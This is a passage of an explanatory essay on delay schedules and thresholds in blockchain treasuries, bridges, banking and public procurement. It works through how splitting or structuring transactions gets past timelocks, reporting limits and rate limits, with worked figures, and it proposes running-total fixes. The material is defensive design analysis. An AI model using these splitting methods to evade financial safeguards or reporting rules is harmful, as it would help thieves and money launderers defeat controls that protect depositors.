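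An approved change normally waits three days. Under the settings in Lido DAO's *LIP-28*, which LDO holders approved in May 2025, a longer wait begins once protesters have locked more than 1% of all stETH. Its length depends on R, the percentage locked. The design by sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), *Dual Governance mechanism design*, makes it rise in a straight line between 1% and 10%. With the approved settings, this gives

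wait in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9

The wait is five days at 1% and 45 days at 10%, rising by about 4.4 days for each percentage point in between. Above 10%, it stays at 45 days.

Suppose a code change enters the queue on 1 June, and protesters lock 5.5% of all stETH on 3 June. The formula gives 5 + 40 × 4.5/9 = 25 days, so the wait lasts until 28 June. Other holders then have three more days to join the protest and extend the wait. If nobody does, the change can take effect on 1 July.

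If some protesters withdraw their tokens and the share falls to 2%, the wait shrinks to about nine days. LDO holders can end the dispute by cancelling the change. If they submit another proposal during the protest, the wait restarts from that date. If protesters still have more than 10% locked after 45 days, Lido blocks changes until it has converted their stETH back into ether that LDO holders can't control.

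Lido still classifies changes by what they could do before it counts objections. Its dual governance process covers changes that could affect depositors, such as new code or different withdrawal rules. A reply in the forum discussion *LIP-28 Dual Governance* confirms that it does not cover treasury management.

Sam and colleagues wanted an active minority to be able to delay a controversial change until less active holders had time to examine it. To do so, the minority has to notice the change, understand it and lock more than 1% of all stETH within three days. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, put Lido's deposits at $33 billion at the time, so 1% was about $330 million. Small depositors could start the longer wait only if a great many acted together or large holders joined them.

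Lido's analysis of the settings, *Dual Governance*, summarises how two research teams modelled this. The teams used the actual distribution of stETH among wallets and assumed various reaction speeds. People who kept stETH in private wallets could protest fairly quickly, but those who held it through exchanges or custodians, or had deposited it in other programs, had to withdraw it first.

One team, 20squares, concluded that the system mostly works against obviously malicious proposals but may fail when a proposal's effects are unclear. It also warned that a rush to lock tokens could congest the network and raise the cost of protesting. In simulations by the other team, CollectifDAO, protests became much less likely to succeed when the first threshold was above 1.5%. Below 0.75%, many more wallets could have taken part in coordinated attacks on the system. The 1% threshold therefore looks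 reasonable, but only if holders react about as fast as the modellers assumed.

Holders who notice a dangerous change early may also prefer to withdraw their deposits in the normal way. This protects them but leaves less stETH available for a protest.

Objections are an unreliable measure of stakes. A well-disguised theft may attract none and so wait only three days, like any harmless change. No depositor objected to the proposal that emptied Term's main vault, so a wait that lengthens with objections would have stayed at its minimum. Objections work better as a reason to extend a minimum wait that already reflects how much the change can do.

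But a large holder could use protests to obstruct changes that everyone else wants. Lido limits this by letting approved changes take effect during a five-hour period after each protest, even if more than 1% of stETH is still locked. Somebody with a little over 1% can therefore delay a change but can't block it forever.

### Constitutional rules in Sweden and the UK

Sweden's parliament can pass an ordinary law with one vote. To amend the constitution, it has to approve the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. As in Aave's system, changes to the basic rules of government go through a slower process even if their immediate effects are small.

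The Swedish wait lasts until after an election, so its length varies. The second vote may come within months if parliament first approves an amendment shortly before an election, or almost four years later if it does so just after one. Such an uneven wait would make little sense if its only purpose were to allow time for review, but the election also lets voters replace the politicians who will give the final approval. Aave's seven-day timelock gives people time to find a fault, but it does not bring in a new group to decide.

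In the UK Parliament, the unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill that the elected House of Commons supports, but cannot block it permanently. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and *money bills*, which deal only with matters such as taxes and public spending, for a month.

Under the British rule, the Lords can delay a money bill for only a twelfth as long as a bill about a minor regulation, even though the money bill may authorise hundreds of billions of pounds of spending. One reason is that a government that can't collect taxes or spend money may soon be unable to pay for public services, while many other reforms can wait a year without much harm. The short limit also reflects the elected chamber's traditional control of public money.

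The delay formula also gives a shorter delay when waiting costs more. For a $10 million payment with an average detection time of eight hours, raising the cost of waiting from $5 to $100 an hour cuts the best delay from 44 hours to 20. An organisation that sorts actions only by their power would miss differences in the cost of waiting. For example, renewing a program's expiring security certificate and giving an outsider permanent access might both require administrator rights, but only the renewal has a deadline.

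The Lords keep a full veto over any bill that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Without that veto, a majority in the Commons could postpone the election at which voters might remove it, and delaying the bill by a year would not solve that problem.

The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, and not the government, certifies which bills are money bills and so get the one-month limit. A bill doesn't qualify if it also contains unrelated provisions, so a government can't get a new voting law through in a month by attaching it to a tax bill. Proposals on a blockchain need a similar rule, because one proposal can contain many instructions, as the Term attacker's did. The whole proposal should wait as long as its most powerful instruction requires.

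## How one large action passes as many small ones

Someone can split one large action into several smaller ones, each in a lower tier. The opposite tactic is bundling, in which a proposer tries to get a dangerous instruction through by combining it with harmless ones.

The CodeHawks treasury sets the delay for each payment separately, so a sum large enough for its seven-day tier can leave at once if it is split into small payments. In a test that CodeHawks published with one of the findings, a program sent 111 payments of 0.9 ETH with no delay, for a total of 99.9 ETH. One more payment would have taken the total past 100 ETH, where the seven-day tier starts. Each payment needs a proposal, three confirmations and an execution, so 112 payments take 560 calls to the contract, which a script can make. The reviewer guessed that network fees would come to 1 or 2 ETH.

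The seven-day wait exists to stop a thief who controls three signers, but that thief can avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones. An outsider cannot, because small payments need the same three confirmations as a large one. Honest people may also split payments. CodeHawks' *Timelock defeated by transaction splitting* mentions a "rushed operator" as well as an attacker.

Splitting can also shorten a wait without removing it. In a test from CodeHawks' *Timelock Bypass via Structuring*, the owner files several payments before executing any. Their delays run at the same time, so eleven payments of just under 10 ETH, filed together, can move more than 100 ETH after one day.

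| Number of payments | Size of each | Time until 100 ETH has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ETH | 7 days |
| 2 | 50 ETH | 2 days |
| 11 | 9.1 ETH | 1 day |
| 101 | 0.99 ETH | None |

The second row is probably the hardest to spot. Reviewers might wonder about 101 identical payments, but two payments of 50 ETH look ordinary and save five days.

One suggested fix is a minimum wait of one day for every payment. This would stop the instant theft, but 100 ETH could still leave after a day in small payments. It would also delay by a day each of the 40 trivial payments that the treasury in the earlier example makes every month. CodeHawks' *Timelock Delay Can Be Bypassed via Transaction Splitting* instead suggests an hour's gap between executions. The 112 small payments would then take more than four and a half days, but eleven payments of just under 10 ETH would take only 34 hours. Other reviewers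 recommended basing the delay on a running total, which deals with the cause.

### Pieces that wait side by side

The flaw does not depend on this contract's particular tiers. Let f(v) be the wait for an action of size v, and suppose larger actions never wait less than smaller ones. If somebody divides a total of V into n equal pieces and requests them all at once, every piece clears after

f(V/n)

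For a given number of pieces n, equal pieces are the best choice, because the largest piece clears last and cannot be smaller than V/n.

As n grows, the size of each piece, V/n, shrinks towards zero. If the wait shrinks towards zero with it, enough splitting can make the total wait as short as the splitter likes. If the schedule imposes no wait up to some amount, the total wait is zero once every piece is within that amount. If every action waits at least an hour, splitting can still reduce the wait for the whole sum to an hour.

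If someone can freely split a large action into small ones, a schedule that sets the delay for each action separately protects no better than a flat delay equal to the schedule's shortest delay. Lengthening the delays for the upper tiers or smoothing the steps between tiers does not help.

### Pieces that wait one after another

A stricter system could start the clock on each piece only after the previous one has taken effect. Then n equal pieces take

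n·f(V/n)

Whether n equal actions taken in a row wait longer in total than the f(V) required for one action of size V depends on the shape of the schedule f. A function is *subadditive* if f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b) for all amounts a and b, which means that two actions in a row wait at least as long as one action of their combined size. If f is subadditive, applying this rule repeatedly gives f(V) ≤ n·f(V/n), so splitting never saves time.

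If the wait rises with the square root of the amount, a quarter of a payment waits half as long as the whole, so four quarters sent one after another take twice as long. If the wait rises in proportion to the amount, splitting the payment doesn't change the total wait. If it rises faster than that, splitting shortens the total wait.

A tier with no wait still defeats the system, because any number of zero waits adds up to zero. The delay formula has this problem because it sets no wait up to $40,000 with the illustrative figures used earlier. The table shows what happens to a $1 million payment under that schedule.

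| Number of pieces | Size of each | Side by side | One after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 26 hours | 26 hours |
| 2 | $500,000 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 10 | $100,000 | 7 hours | 73 hours |
| 20 | $50,000 | 2 hours | 36 hours |
| 25 | $40,000 | None | None |

A designer who tested only two or ten pieces would conclude that the queue works.

Large jumps in delay between tiers cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the CodeHawks treasury had a one-day minimum delay and handled one payment at a time. A payment of 99 ETH followed by one of 1 ETH would take three days in total, while a single payment of 100 ETH would take seven. The top tier's delay would have to fall to three days to remove the advantage of splitting the payment.

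The queue would also be too slow for an honest treasury. With a one-day minimum, the 50 monthly payments in the earlier example need 58 days of waiting, but a queue that handles them one at a time can fit only about 30 days of waiting into a month. Separate queues for each recipient would relieve the congestion, but a thief could then split the money among many recipients.

### When splitting stops paying

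Each extra payment adds fees and effort. Suppose the payments wait at the same time under the schedule in the table, and the sender loses $5 for every hour that the $1 million is delayed. Sending two payments instead of one saves about $28 in delay losses, and each further payment saves less. An honest sender will therefore not split the $1 million if an extra payment costs more than $28. If an extra payment costs $10, the best choice is four payments, which cuts the wait from 26 hours to 15.

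A thief has much more to gain from splitting. Under the formula's assumptions, reviewers stop 96% of $1 million thefts during the 26-hour wait, so the thief keeps $40,000 on average. Splitting the theft into n payments, up to 25, shortens the wait and raises that average to n × $40,000. A fee would have to exceed $40,000 per payment to make splitting unprofitable.

That figure equals the largest payment with no wait, and something similar holds for any schedule with a no-wait tier. A thief who steals twice as much needs twice as many payments, so the fees grow in proportion to the proceeds. If the delay would almost certainly have stopped the theft, splitting is profitable until the fee for each payment is nearly as large as the payment. In the CodeHawks treasury, the reviewer's guess implies a fee of 0.01 to 0.02 ETH per payment, while each payment can carry almost 1 ETH. A fee high enough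 to deter thieves would make the no-wait tier useless to everyone else.

Detection is a more promising way to limit splitting. If a monitor spots the pattern and someone can freeze the wallet after the tenth payment of 0.9 ETH, the thief gets 9 ETH instead of 100. But the alarm has to work within minutes, whereas the seven-day wait leaves time for a slow alarm.

### Cash deposits below the reporting line

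Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. This rule gives people the same reason to split a large transaction as a delay would. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days to avoid a report. Lawyers call this *structuring*. Lincoln Daily News traces the law against it to the 1980s, when drug traffickers in Miami sent many people, known as "smurfs", from branch to branch to make small deposits.

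The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes structuring a crime only when it is done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The regulation reprinted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* covers deposits spread over several banks and days, even if they never pass $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

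People still split large sums into smaller transactions to avoid reporting requirements, which is called structuring. FinCEN's *Structuring and Tax Charges* describes a charity operator who deposited over $1 million in more than 100 cash transactions, sometimes visiting several branches in a day. In Australia, AUSTRAC's *Offender structures $2.5 million over five years to evade tax* describes a shopkeeper whose many deposits included 28 of A$9,500 to a credit card account. US prosecutors brought 787 structuring cases against 1,126 defendants between 2009 and 2014.

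Prosecutions cover only people who were caught, so they cannot show how common splitting is. Suspicious activity reports from the pandemic are better evidence of how people choose it. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examined ten years of these reports, which US financial firms file. Reports of structuring rose when many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. The study suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of such businesses, and turned to small deposits when they could no longer do so. But the reports reflect what banks found suspicious, so some of the rise could have come from honest customers whose habits changed.

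A low threshold also produces many reports. According to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), the $10,000 threshold has not changed in over fifty years, and financial firms filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. The committee cites a government audit that found law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds. That would spare honest customers, but doubling the threshold would also halve the number of deposits a criminal needs to avoid a report.

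### Public contracts just below a threshold

Governments usually require open competition for contracts above a set value and allow simpler procedures for smaller ones. Officials can avoid the stricter rules by dividing a purchase or by setting its value artificially low. Both practices produce more contracts than expected just below the threshold, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* (2020) describes a kitchen renovation at an air base in Spain with a budget of €49,000 for supplies. The limit for awarding such contracts without open competition was €15,000, and officials divided the work into six small contracts. Civio's *The invasion of the €14,999.99 minor contracts* (2020) describes a public body that had paid a company exactly €17,999.99 a year to run some ornamental fountains. After the limit fell, the public body cut the price to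 €14,900 without splitting the work. Civio's *Minor contracts* reports that almost 10% of goods and services contracts in its investigation were between €14,900 and €14,999.99.

To measure bunching just below a threshold, researchers have to estimate how many contracts would be there without it. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, used a Czech reform of July 2006 that let officials invite at least five firms of their choice to bid, instead of opening the competition to everyone, if they expected the contract to cost less than a set amount. For construction, the limit was 20 million koruna, about $1 million. An earlier version in a thesis, Palguta (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion.

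The first method sorts contracts into bands of 250,000 koruna and counts the contracts in each. It then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold, and compares the actual number in those three with the number the curve predicts. Construction had 581 more contracts there than predicted. The thesis reports this as an excess of 935%, compared with 200% for goods and 303% for services. These percentages are easy to misread because they compare the excess across all three bands with the expected number in one. For construction, the three bands together held roughly four times as many contracts as expected. Altogether, about 11% of the contracts awarded under the simplified procedure appeared to be there because of manipulation.

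Measuring bunching against a smooth curve can exaggerate it because officials like round numbers, and Czech contracts already clustered at whole millions before the reform. The second method therefore compares the number of contracts in each band before and after July 2006. The number in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The construction spike also stayed at 20 million koruna as prices changed between 2007 and 2010, which makes it unlikely that the government just happened to need many projects of that size.

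Some of this manipulation looks corrupt. The chance that a construction contract just below the threshold went to a firm with hidden owners roughly tripled after the reform. But the study measures values that officials set too low, without separating out the cases where they split a larger contract.

In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) tried to separate shifting from splitting in about 120,000 Colombian contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Colombia has two thresholds, each leading to a more complicated kind of auction, and both depend on the buyer's annual budget. Two public bodies of nearly the same size can therefore face different thresholds, so one shows how the other might have behaved without its threshold.

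Buyers had 931 more contracts than the comparison group just below the lower threshold and 889 fewer just above it. Splitting contracts would have added more below the threshold than it removed above. The two numbers nearly match, so most buyers had probably reduced a contract's stated value instead. Around the higher threshold, there were 87 extra contracts below and 154 missing above. Ivars and Olave Cruz think splitting matters more there, but buyers could also have abandoned some of the missing purchases.

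They also searched for splits directly by looking for contracts of the same type, from the same buyer, within seven days of each other, and with similar lengths and values. A careful official could escape this search by varying the amounts or waiting a month. Around the higher threshold, they even found more suspected splits in the comparison group, so the search is weak evidence about what happens there.

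The mathematical model gives a better reason to expect splitting at higher thresholds. Every extra contract requires another auction, and a low threshold may keep each contract too small to justify the work. Similarly, a thief splitting a payment needs each piece to be worth more than its fee.

Bunching appears in other countries and under other rules. In *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, Tas (2019) judged that 10% to 13% of the European authorities examined were probably bunching. In *Threshold of shadows*, Fontana and d'Agostino (2025) found contract values clustered just below the amount at which Italian towns must screen suppliers for mafia links. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works where appointed officials led the administration, but not where elected ones did.

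Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Tas found that prices below the threshold were 18% to 28% higher at authorities that were likely to be bunching, though such authorities may overpay for other reasons. In Colombia, manipulation around the lower threshold had almost no bad effects, perhaps because buyers had to hold an auction either way and could not choose a favoured supplier. *Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) found that US contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse afterwards. If honest users of a delay system often split their payments, its managers should therefore consider whether the threshold is too low before they tighten enforcement.

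### Evasion and innocent small actions

A shop that takes about $9,500 in cash each day may innocently deposit that amount every evening. In guidance summarised in Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), US regulators told banks that a deposit at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. A report is required only if the bank also knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity.

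Spain's procurement supervisor allows several small contracts with one company if each makes sense on its own, according to Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020). Two unrelated repairs would pass, but a contract for half a kitchen might not. Civio counted more than 6,500 awards that broke the rule in the first seven months of 2019, but it used the strictest reading, which adds together all of a company's small contracts. Some of those awards may therefore have been lawful under the supervisor's test.

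Bunching statistics cannot show which individual contracts were manipulated. In the Czech figures, roughly a quarter of the construction contracts just below the threshold, about half of the service contracts and 60% of the goods contracts would have been there anyway. An auditor who treated every such contract as manipulated would accuse many honest officials.

A delay system can avoid much of this difficulty because it does not have to prove a motive before delaying an action. Suppose a company pays 50 salaries of $5,000 from one file. The company isn't trying to evade anything, but if a thief has replaced the account numbers in the file, it could lose $250,000, as much as from one large fraudulent payment. It makes sense to base the delay for the whole batch on that total. If the file is correct, the payments will have been held unnecessarily, but the company can reduce the harm by submitting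 the file a few days before payday.

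## Counting small actions together

To stop people from splitting payments, a system can base each delay on a running total instead of a single payment. When somebody requests a payment, the system adds it to what has recently left the account and applies the delay for the total. In the CodeHawks treasury, a second payment of 0.9 ETH on the same day would count as 1.8 ETH and wait a day. How well this works depends mostly on how long each payment stays in the total and whose payments are included.

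### Windows and buckets

Websites have a similar problem when they limit how many requests each user can send. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, compares the usual ways of counting. A *fixed window* resets the count at set times, such as midnight. A user can spend one day's allowance at 11:59 p.m. and the next day's at 12:01 a.m., so twice the limit gets through in two minutes. A rolling window covers the most recent 24 hours, so at 12:01 a.m. it still counts what was used at 11:59 p.m.

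A *token bucket* is an allowance that refills at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. Over any period, it allows at most that maximum plus the amount refilled. The table compares the three methods for an allowance of 1 ETH a day.

| Method | Most that can leave in a few minutes | In 24 hours | In seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 2 ETH | 2 ETH | 8 ETH |
| Rolling window | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 7 ETH |
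| Token bucket | 1 ETH | 2 ETH | 8 ETH |

Over a week the methods hardly differ, but a fixed window lets a thief take twice as much before anyone can react. A smaller bucket can match the rolling window's daily limit. One that holds 0.5 ETH and refills at 0.5 ETH a day releases at most 1 ETH in any 24 hours, but it can never allow a single payment of 0.9 ETH.

A rolling window takes more memory because it has to store each payment. For a million users with 100 requests each, Guan puts the memory use at 800 megabytes, compared with 16 for either of the other methods. A treasury that makes 50 payments a month can ignore the difference and use the rolling window.

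The system also has to check the total and record the new payment in a single step. Suppose 0.5 ETH has left today and two servers each check a payment of 0.4 ETH at once. Each calculates a total of 0.9 ETH and lets its payment through. Guan's design prevents this on a single copy of the ledger, but it allows copies to differ briefly so that the service can keep running when a server fails. That is reasonable for web requests, but for irreversible payments it is safer to wait until the copies match.

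Some blockchains still use windows that reset. Cosmos' *Setting Rate Limits* describes software that can, for example, block further transfers of a token once a net 10% of its supply has left in a day. One full allowance can leave just before a reset and another just after. Changing the limit also resets the count to zero, so if 9% had already left and voters lowered the limit to 5%, another 5% could leave immediately.

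### Repairing the treasury

CodeHawks reviewers suggested several running totals, but a thief can still get around each one by splitting a payment. One adds each payment to a seven-day total when the owner proposes it, then subtracts it once the money has left. A thief who executes each payment of 0.9 ETH before proposing the next never pushes the total above 0.9 ETH, so the theft in 111 payments still works. Another keeps a separate total for each day. With this fixed window, almost 100 ETH could leave just before midnight and almost 100 more just after it, with a wait of only two days.

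A third repair on CodeHawks is described as using a rolling window, but its code resets the total after 24 hours. Even a true 24-hour rolling window would be too short. Suppose a thief files payments of 9.9 ETH and 90.1 ETH together. The smaller payment leaves after a day. Just over a day later, it no longer counts toward the total, and the larger payment has waited the two days that 90.1 ETH requires, so it can leave too. The thief gets all 100 ETH in just over two days instead of seven.

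A running total works only if moving a sum in small amounts takes at least as long as the delay this avoids, and the designer has to check this for every tier. Moving 100 ETH through the free tier at 1 ETH a day would take more than three months, so a designer who checked only that tier would miss the two-day theft.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to make each window as long as the wait it triggers. The treasury would apply the longest wait in this table that the new payment qualifies for.

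| Wait | Total, including the new payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 100 ETH or more | Last seven days |
| Two days | 10 ETH or more | Last two days |
| One day | 1 ETH or more | Last 24 hours |
| None | Any other payment | |

If someone tried to move 100 ETH in less than seven days, all the payments would fall within one seven-day window. The payment that brought the total to 100 ETH would have to wait seven days from its proposal.

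This version would still cause many false holds, because after an honest payment of 100 ETH, every small payment in the following week would also wait seven days. The treasury can avoid this by leaving out of each total any payment that has already waited at least as long as the delay that total triggers. The 100 ETH payment has waited seven days, so it drops out of all three totals. A payment of 40 ETH that waited two days counts only toward the seven-day total. This doesn't help a thief, because a payment that has waited seven days can't be part of a theft that takes less than seven days.

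With this repair, just under 1 ETH can leave each day without a wait. A thief could take about 7 ETH (roughly $10,700) in a week without a delay, compared with all 100 ETH before. The thief could still take almost 100 ETH after two days, because the original schedule allows that for a single payment. If two days is too short, the treasury has to change the schedule.

The effect on honest payments depends on their timing. Suppose the treasury's 40 trivial monthly payments are 0.2 ETH each. If it makes two every working day, none is delayed. If it makes all 40 on the last day of the month, four go out immediately and 36 wait a day. The release time shown to an employee may also become later if a colleague uses the free allowance first, so the wallet should describe the time as provisional.

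### Singapore's rule against emptying accounts

Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's seven major retail banks have used a running total of withdrawals to slow scams. The rule covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a digital transfer and the previous 24 hours' withdrawals would together take out more than half of the account's balance, the bank holds that transfer and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them.

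Suppose a customer with S$100,000 sends S$30,000 at 9 a.m., S$15,000 at noon and S$10,000 at 3 p.m. The third transfer brings the total to 55% of the S$100,000, so the bank holds or rejects it. The bank would do the same with a later S$20 payment for dinner. The customer can cancel a held transfer during the 24-hour hold, and otherwise the bank releases it automatically. A customer with an urgent payment can verify it with the bank. Recurring payments and bills from recognised organisations are exempt, and the rule does not affect cash withdrawals.

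The test comes from a framework for sharing losses from phishing, in which scammers trick people into revealing their bank details. Chia (2024), in *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*, reports that a bank must repay the victim in full if it fails to hold such a transfer or block it until the customer confirms. Banks therefore have a financial reason to apply the rule strictly.

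The rule allows large transfers without a hold if they stay below the halfway mark. CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* quotes Kelvin Law, an accounting academic, who expects people to send 49% at a time and points out that large balances get less protection. A thief who took half of what remained every 24 hours could remove S$500,000 from a S$1 million account on the first day and the rest over the next five. This takes longer than the one-day hold on a single transfer of the full amount, so it meets the condition on timing. But half the money leaves immediately, whereas the hold would have given the customer a day to stop the full S$1 million from leaving. A designer therefore also has to limit how much can leave immediately.

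Banks also need to choose which balance to compare with the S$50,000 minimum. If a bank used the balance after each transfer, a thief could take S$49,500 from an account of S$99,000, bringing it below the minimum, and then take the other half immediately. Using the highest balance of the past 24 hours prevents this, although the thief could still take the rest a day later.

Testing each account separately creates a larger gap, as the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) confirms. A customer with S$120,000 in three accounts of S$40,000 gets no protection from this rule, though other fraud checks still apply. Law suggests that customers keep a second account below S$50,000 to avoid the delay. The banks say a lower minimum would produce too many false alerts.

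Adding up all of a customer's accounts would solve this problem but create another. If the customer had S$60,000 in one account and S$200,000 in another, a thief could empty the smaller one while taking only 23% of the combined balance. The bank should therefore test both the individual account and the combined balance, and hold the transfer if either test requires it.

Linking accounts at different banks is harder. *Response To Two Letters On Delays In Banks Processing Local Fund Transfers* (Ong-Ang and Chew, 2025) rejects a customer's request to exempt transfers between people's own accounts. It explains that a bank can't verify who owns an account elsewhere, and that scammers sometimes move money between a victim's accounts before taking it. With an exemption, a scammer could move S$79,000 of an S$80,000 balance to the victim's account at another bank and drain it from there. A scam-detection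 system shared by banks could eventually help. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that Singapore's central bank will begin a study for one early in 2027.

It is hard to tell how much the rule has reduced losses. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that scam losses fell to S$410.6 million from more than S$500 million a year earlier. CNA had reported S$456.4 million for that earlier period, which would make the fall about 10% instead of at least 18%. Losses had also been falling before the rule began. On false holds, Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag are legitimate, but gives no figure.

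### The Wormhole Governor

Wormhole is a bridge that lets people move tokens between blockchains. Nineteen organisations called Guardians watch for transfers, and the receiving blockchain accepts a transfer once 13 of them have signed it. A fault on one blockchain could let a thief create counterfeit tokens there and exchange them through the bridge for real ones elsewhere. In February 2022, a thief did this with counterfeit ether on the Solana blockchain.

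The Governor is a program that Guardians can run to slow such thefts. *Update Governor whitepaper* (tbjump, 2023) lists resistance to splitting among the program's goals. Each blockchain has a threshold for single transfers and a daily limit for smaller ones, both in dollars. For a time, Sei, a new blockchain, had a threshold of $100,000 and a daily limit of $1 million. The table uses those amounts and draws on Wormhole's *Governor*, an earlier version of the design.

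| Transfer from Sei | When Guardians sign it | Counts toward the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | After 24 hours | No |
| Smaller, and within the daily limit | At once | Yes |
| Smaller, and over the limit until room appears within 24 hours | When room appears | Yes |
| Smaller, and still over the limit after 24 hours | After 24 hours | No |
| Any waiting transfer that 13 Guardians choose to release | At once | No |

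The Governor uses a rolling window, so room for new transfers opens up as earlier ones become more than 24 hours old. As in the repaired treasury, a transfer that has waited the full day doesn't count toward the limit. If it did, a $1 million transfer that had already waited would still use up everyone else's allowance.

During the wait, each Guardian can delete a suspicious transfer from its own queue. Seven deletions block the transfer, because the 12 remaining Guardians are too few to sign it. A Guardian can also restart the 24-hour wait to allow more time for an investigation. If nobody acts, the transfer goes through after 24 hours, regardless of its size.

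Suppose a thief sends $9.9 million in counterfeit tokens from Sei as 100 transfers of $99,000. Ten leave immediately, and the Guardians have up to a day to stop the other 90, so the Governor cuts the immediate loss by 90%. But a thief moving $900,000 can avoid the 24-hour wait for a single transfer of that size by splitting it into ten transfers of $90,000, which all fit within the daily limit and leave at once.

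The Governor thus fails the condition on slow movement for any sum between its two limits. Lowering the daily limit to $100,000 would fix this, but everyone who uses Sei shares that allowance, so most ordinary transfers would have to wait. The gap between the limits is larger on Ethereum, where Wormhole doubled the daily limit to $200 million in a software update and separately raised the threshold for single transfers from $5 million to $20 million. With those settings, a thief could split almost $200 million into pieces below $20 million and move it all without a wait, if nobody else had used the allowance. The daily limit, which is ten times the threshold in both examples, is therefore the better measure of the risk.

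### Held transfers during the Sei airdrop

The launch of the Sei blockchain in August 2023 showed how a shared limit can delay honest users. Sei was rewarding people with free tokens, called an airdrop, for moving assets onto it, and about 1.5 million accounts were eligible. Wormhole's *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain* describes how the Guardians raised the daily limit from $200,000 to $500,000 and then to $1 million within a week, but traffic used up each new limit.

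At one point, one Guardian's records showed the Governor holding 1,717 transfers from Sei worth a total of $7,083,474. They averaged about $4,100, far below the $100,000 threshold, so most were waiting because of other people's transfers, not their own size. This is good evidence that the Governor held many legitimate transfers. Nobody reported checking every transfer, but the airdrop explains the traffic, and nobody in the discussion mentioned a theft.

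Participants proposed a new daily limit of $5 million. One supported it but warned against a much higher one, because the risk of a fault spreading to other blockchains is highest when a blockchain is new. A launch therefore brings heavy traffic when a strict limit is most useful. Another participant expected a higher limit on Sei to use up the limits on Arbitrum and Optimism, the blockchains at the other end of many of these transfers.

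### Counting net flows

Raising limits does little when the same money moves back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a trader sends $90,000 from Sei to Ethereum and brings it back, 11 times in a day. The outgoing transfers total $990,000, almost the whole daily limit of $1 million, even though all the money is back on Sei by the end of the day. Wormhole suspected that loops like this, often by traders exploiting price differences, explained why about ten blockchains were often close to their limits. The proposal warned that the Guardians would face constant pressure to raise the limits until the limits no longer protected anyone.

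The remedy was to subtract incoming transfers from outgoing ones. In a simulation on a week of past transfers, this *net flow* never exceeded 35% of any existing limit, while several blockchains reached 100% of their limits when only outgoing transfers were counted. Wormhole suggested that the Guardians could even halve the limits. The simulation assumed that demand would stay the same, but faster transfers might attract more traffic.

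Wormhole (2024) announced the change in June 2024. Only incoming transfers of certain *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a steady value, reduce the total. Stablecoins made up a large share of the traffic, and leaving out other tokens keeps a sudden price change from creating a false allowance. Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions* confirms that the Governor still tracked flows in both directions in July 2026.

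Net counting also lets a thief steal more on a day with heavy incoming transfers. If honest users bring $20 million of stablecoins into a blockchain with a $1 million limit, a thief could send out $21 million of counterfeit tokens in small transfers before the net flow reached the limit. A second limit on outgoing transfers alone, set well above normal traffic, would cap this loss.

Pressure for higher limits continued after the change. Wormhole's *Releases* records that Ethereum's daily limit later rose from $50 million to $100 million, before the update that raised it to $200 million. Net counting removes loops from the total, but money that people move out and leave there still counts toward the limit.

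### Nirvana's pool limit

Nirvana's retired lending service, which its documentation calls Parallel, tried to combine delays on individual withdrawals with a shared limit. Parallel's *Withdrawal and Borrow TimeLock* lists separate thresholds for each token. For USDC, a stablecoin worth about $1, withdrawals below 105,000 waited for one block, about 12 seconds on Ethereum. Withdrawals from 105,000 to 400,000 waited two hours, and larger ones waited six hours, though another part of the page gives 12 hours and 10 minutes for the top tier.

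Parallel based its thresholds on the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles of past transactions, so most users would hardly notice the delays. Even the one-block wait was meant to stop thieves who depend on a *flash loan*, a huge loan that requires no collateral but has to be repaid within the same block. With the wait, the stolen money would arrive too late to repay the loan.

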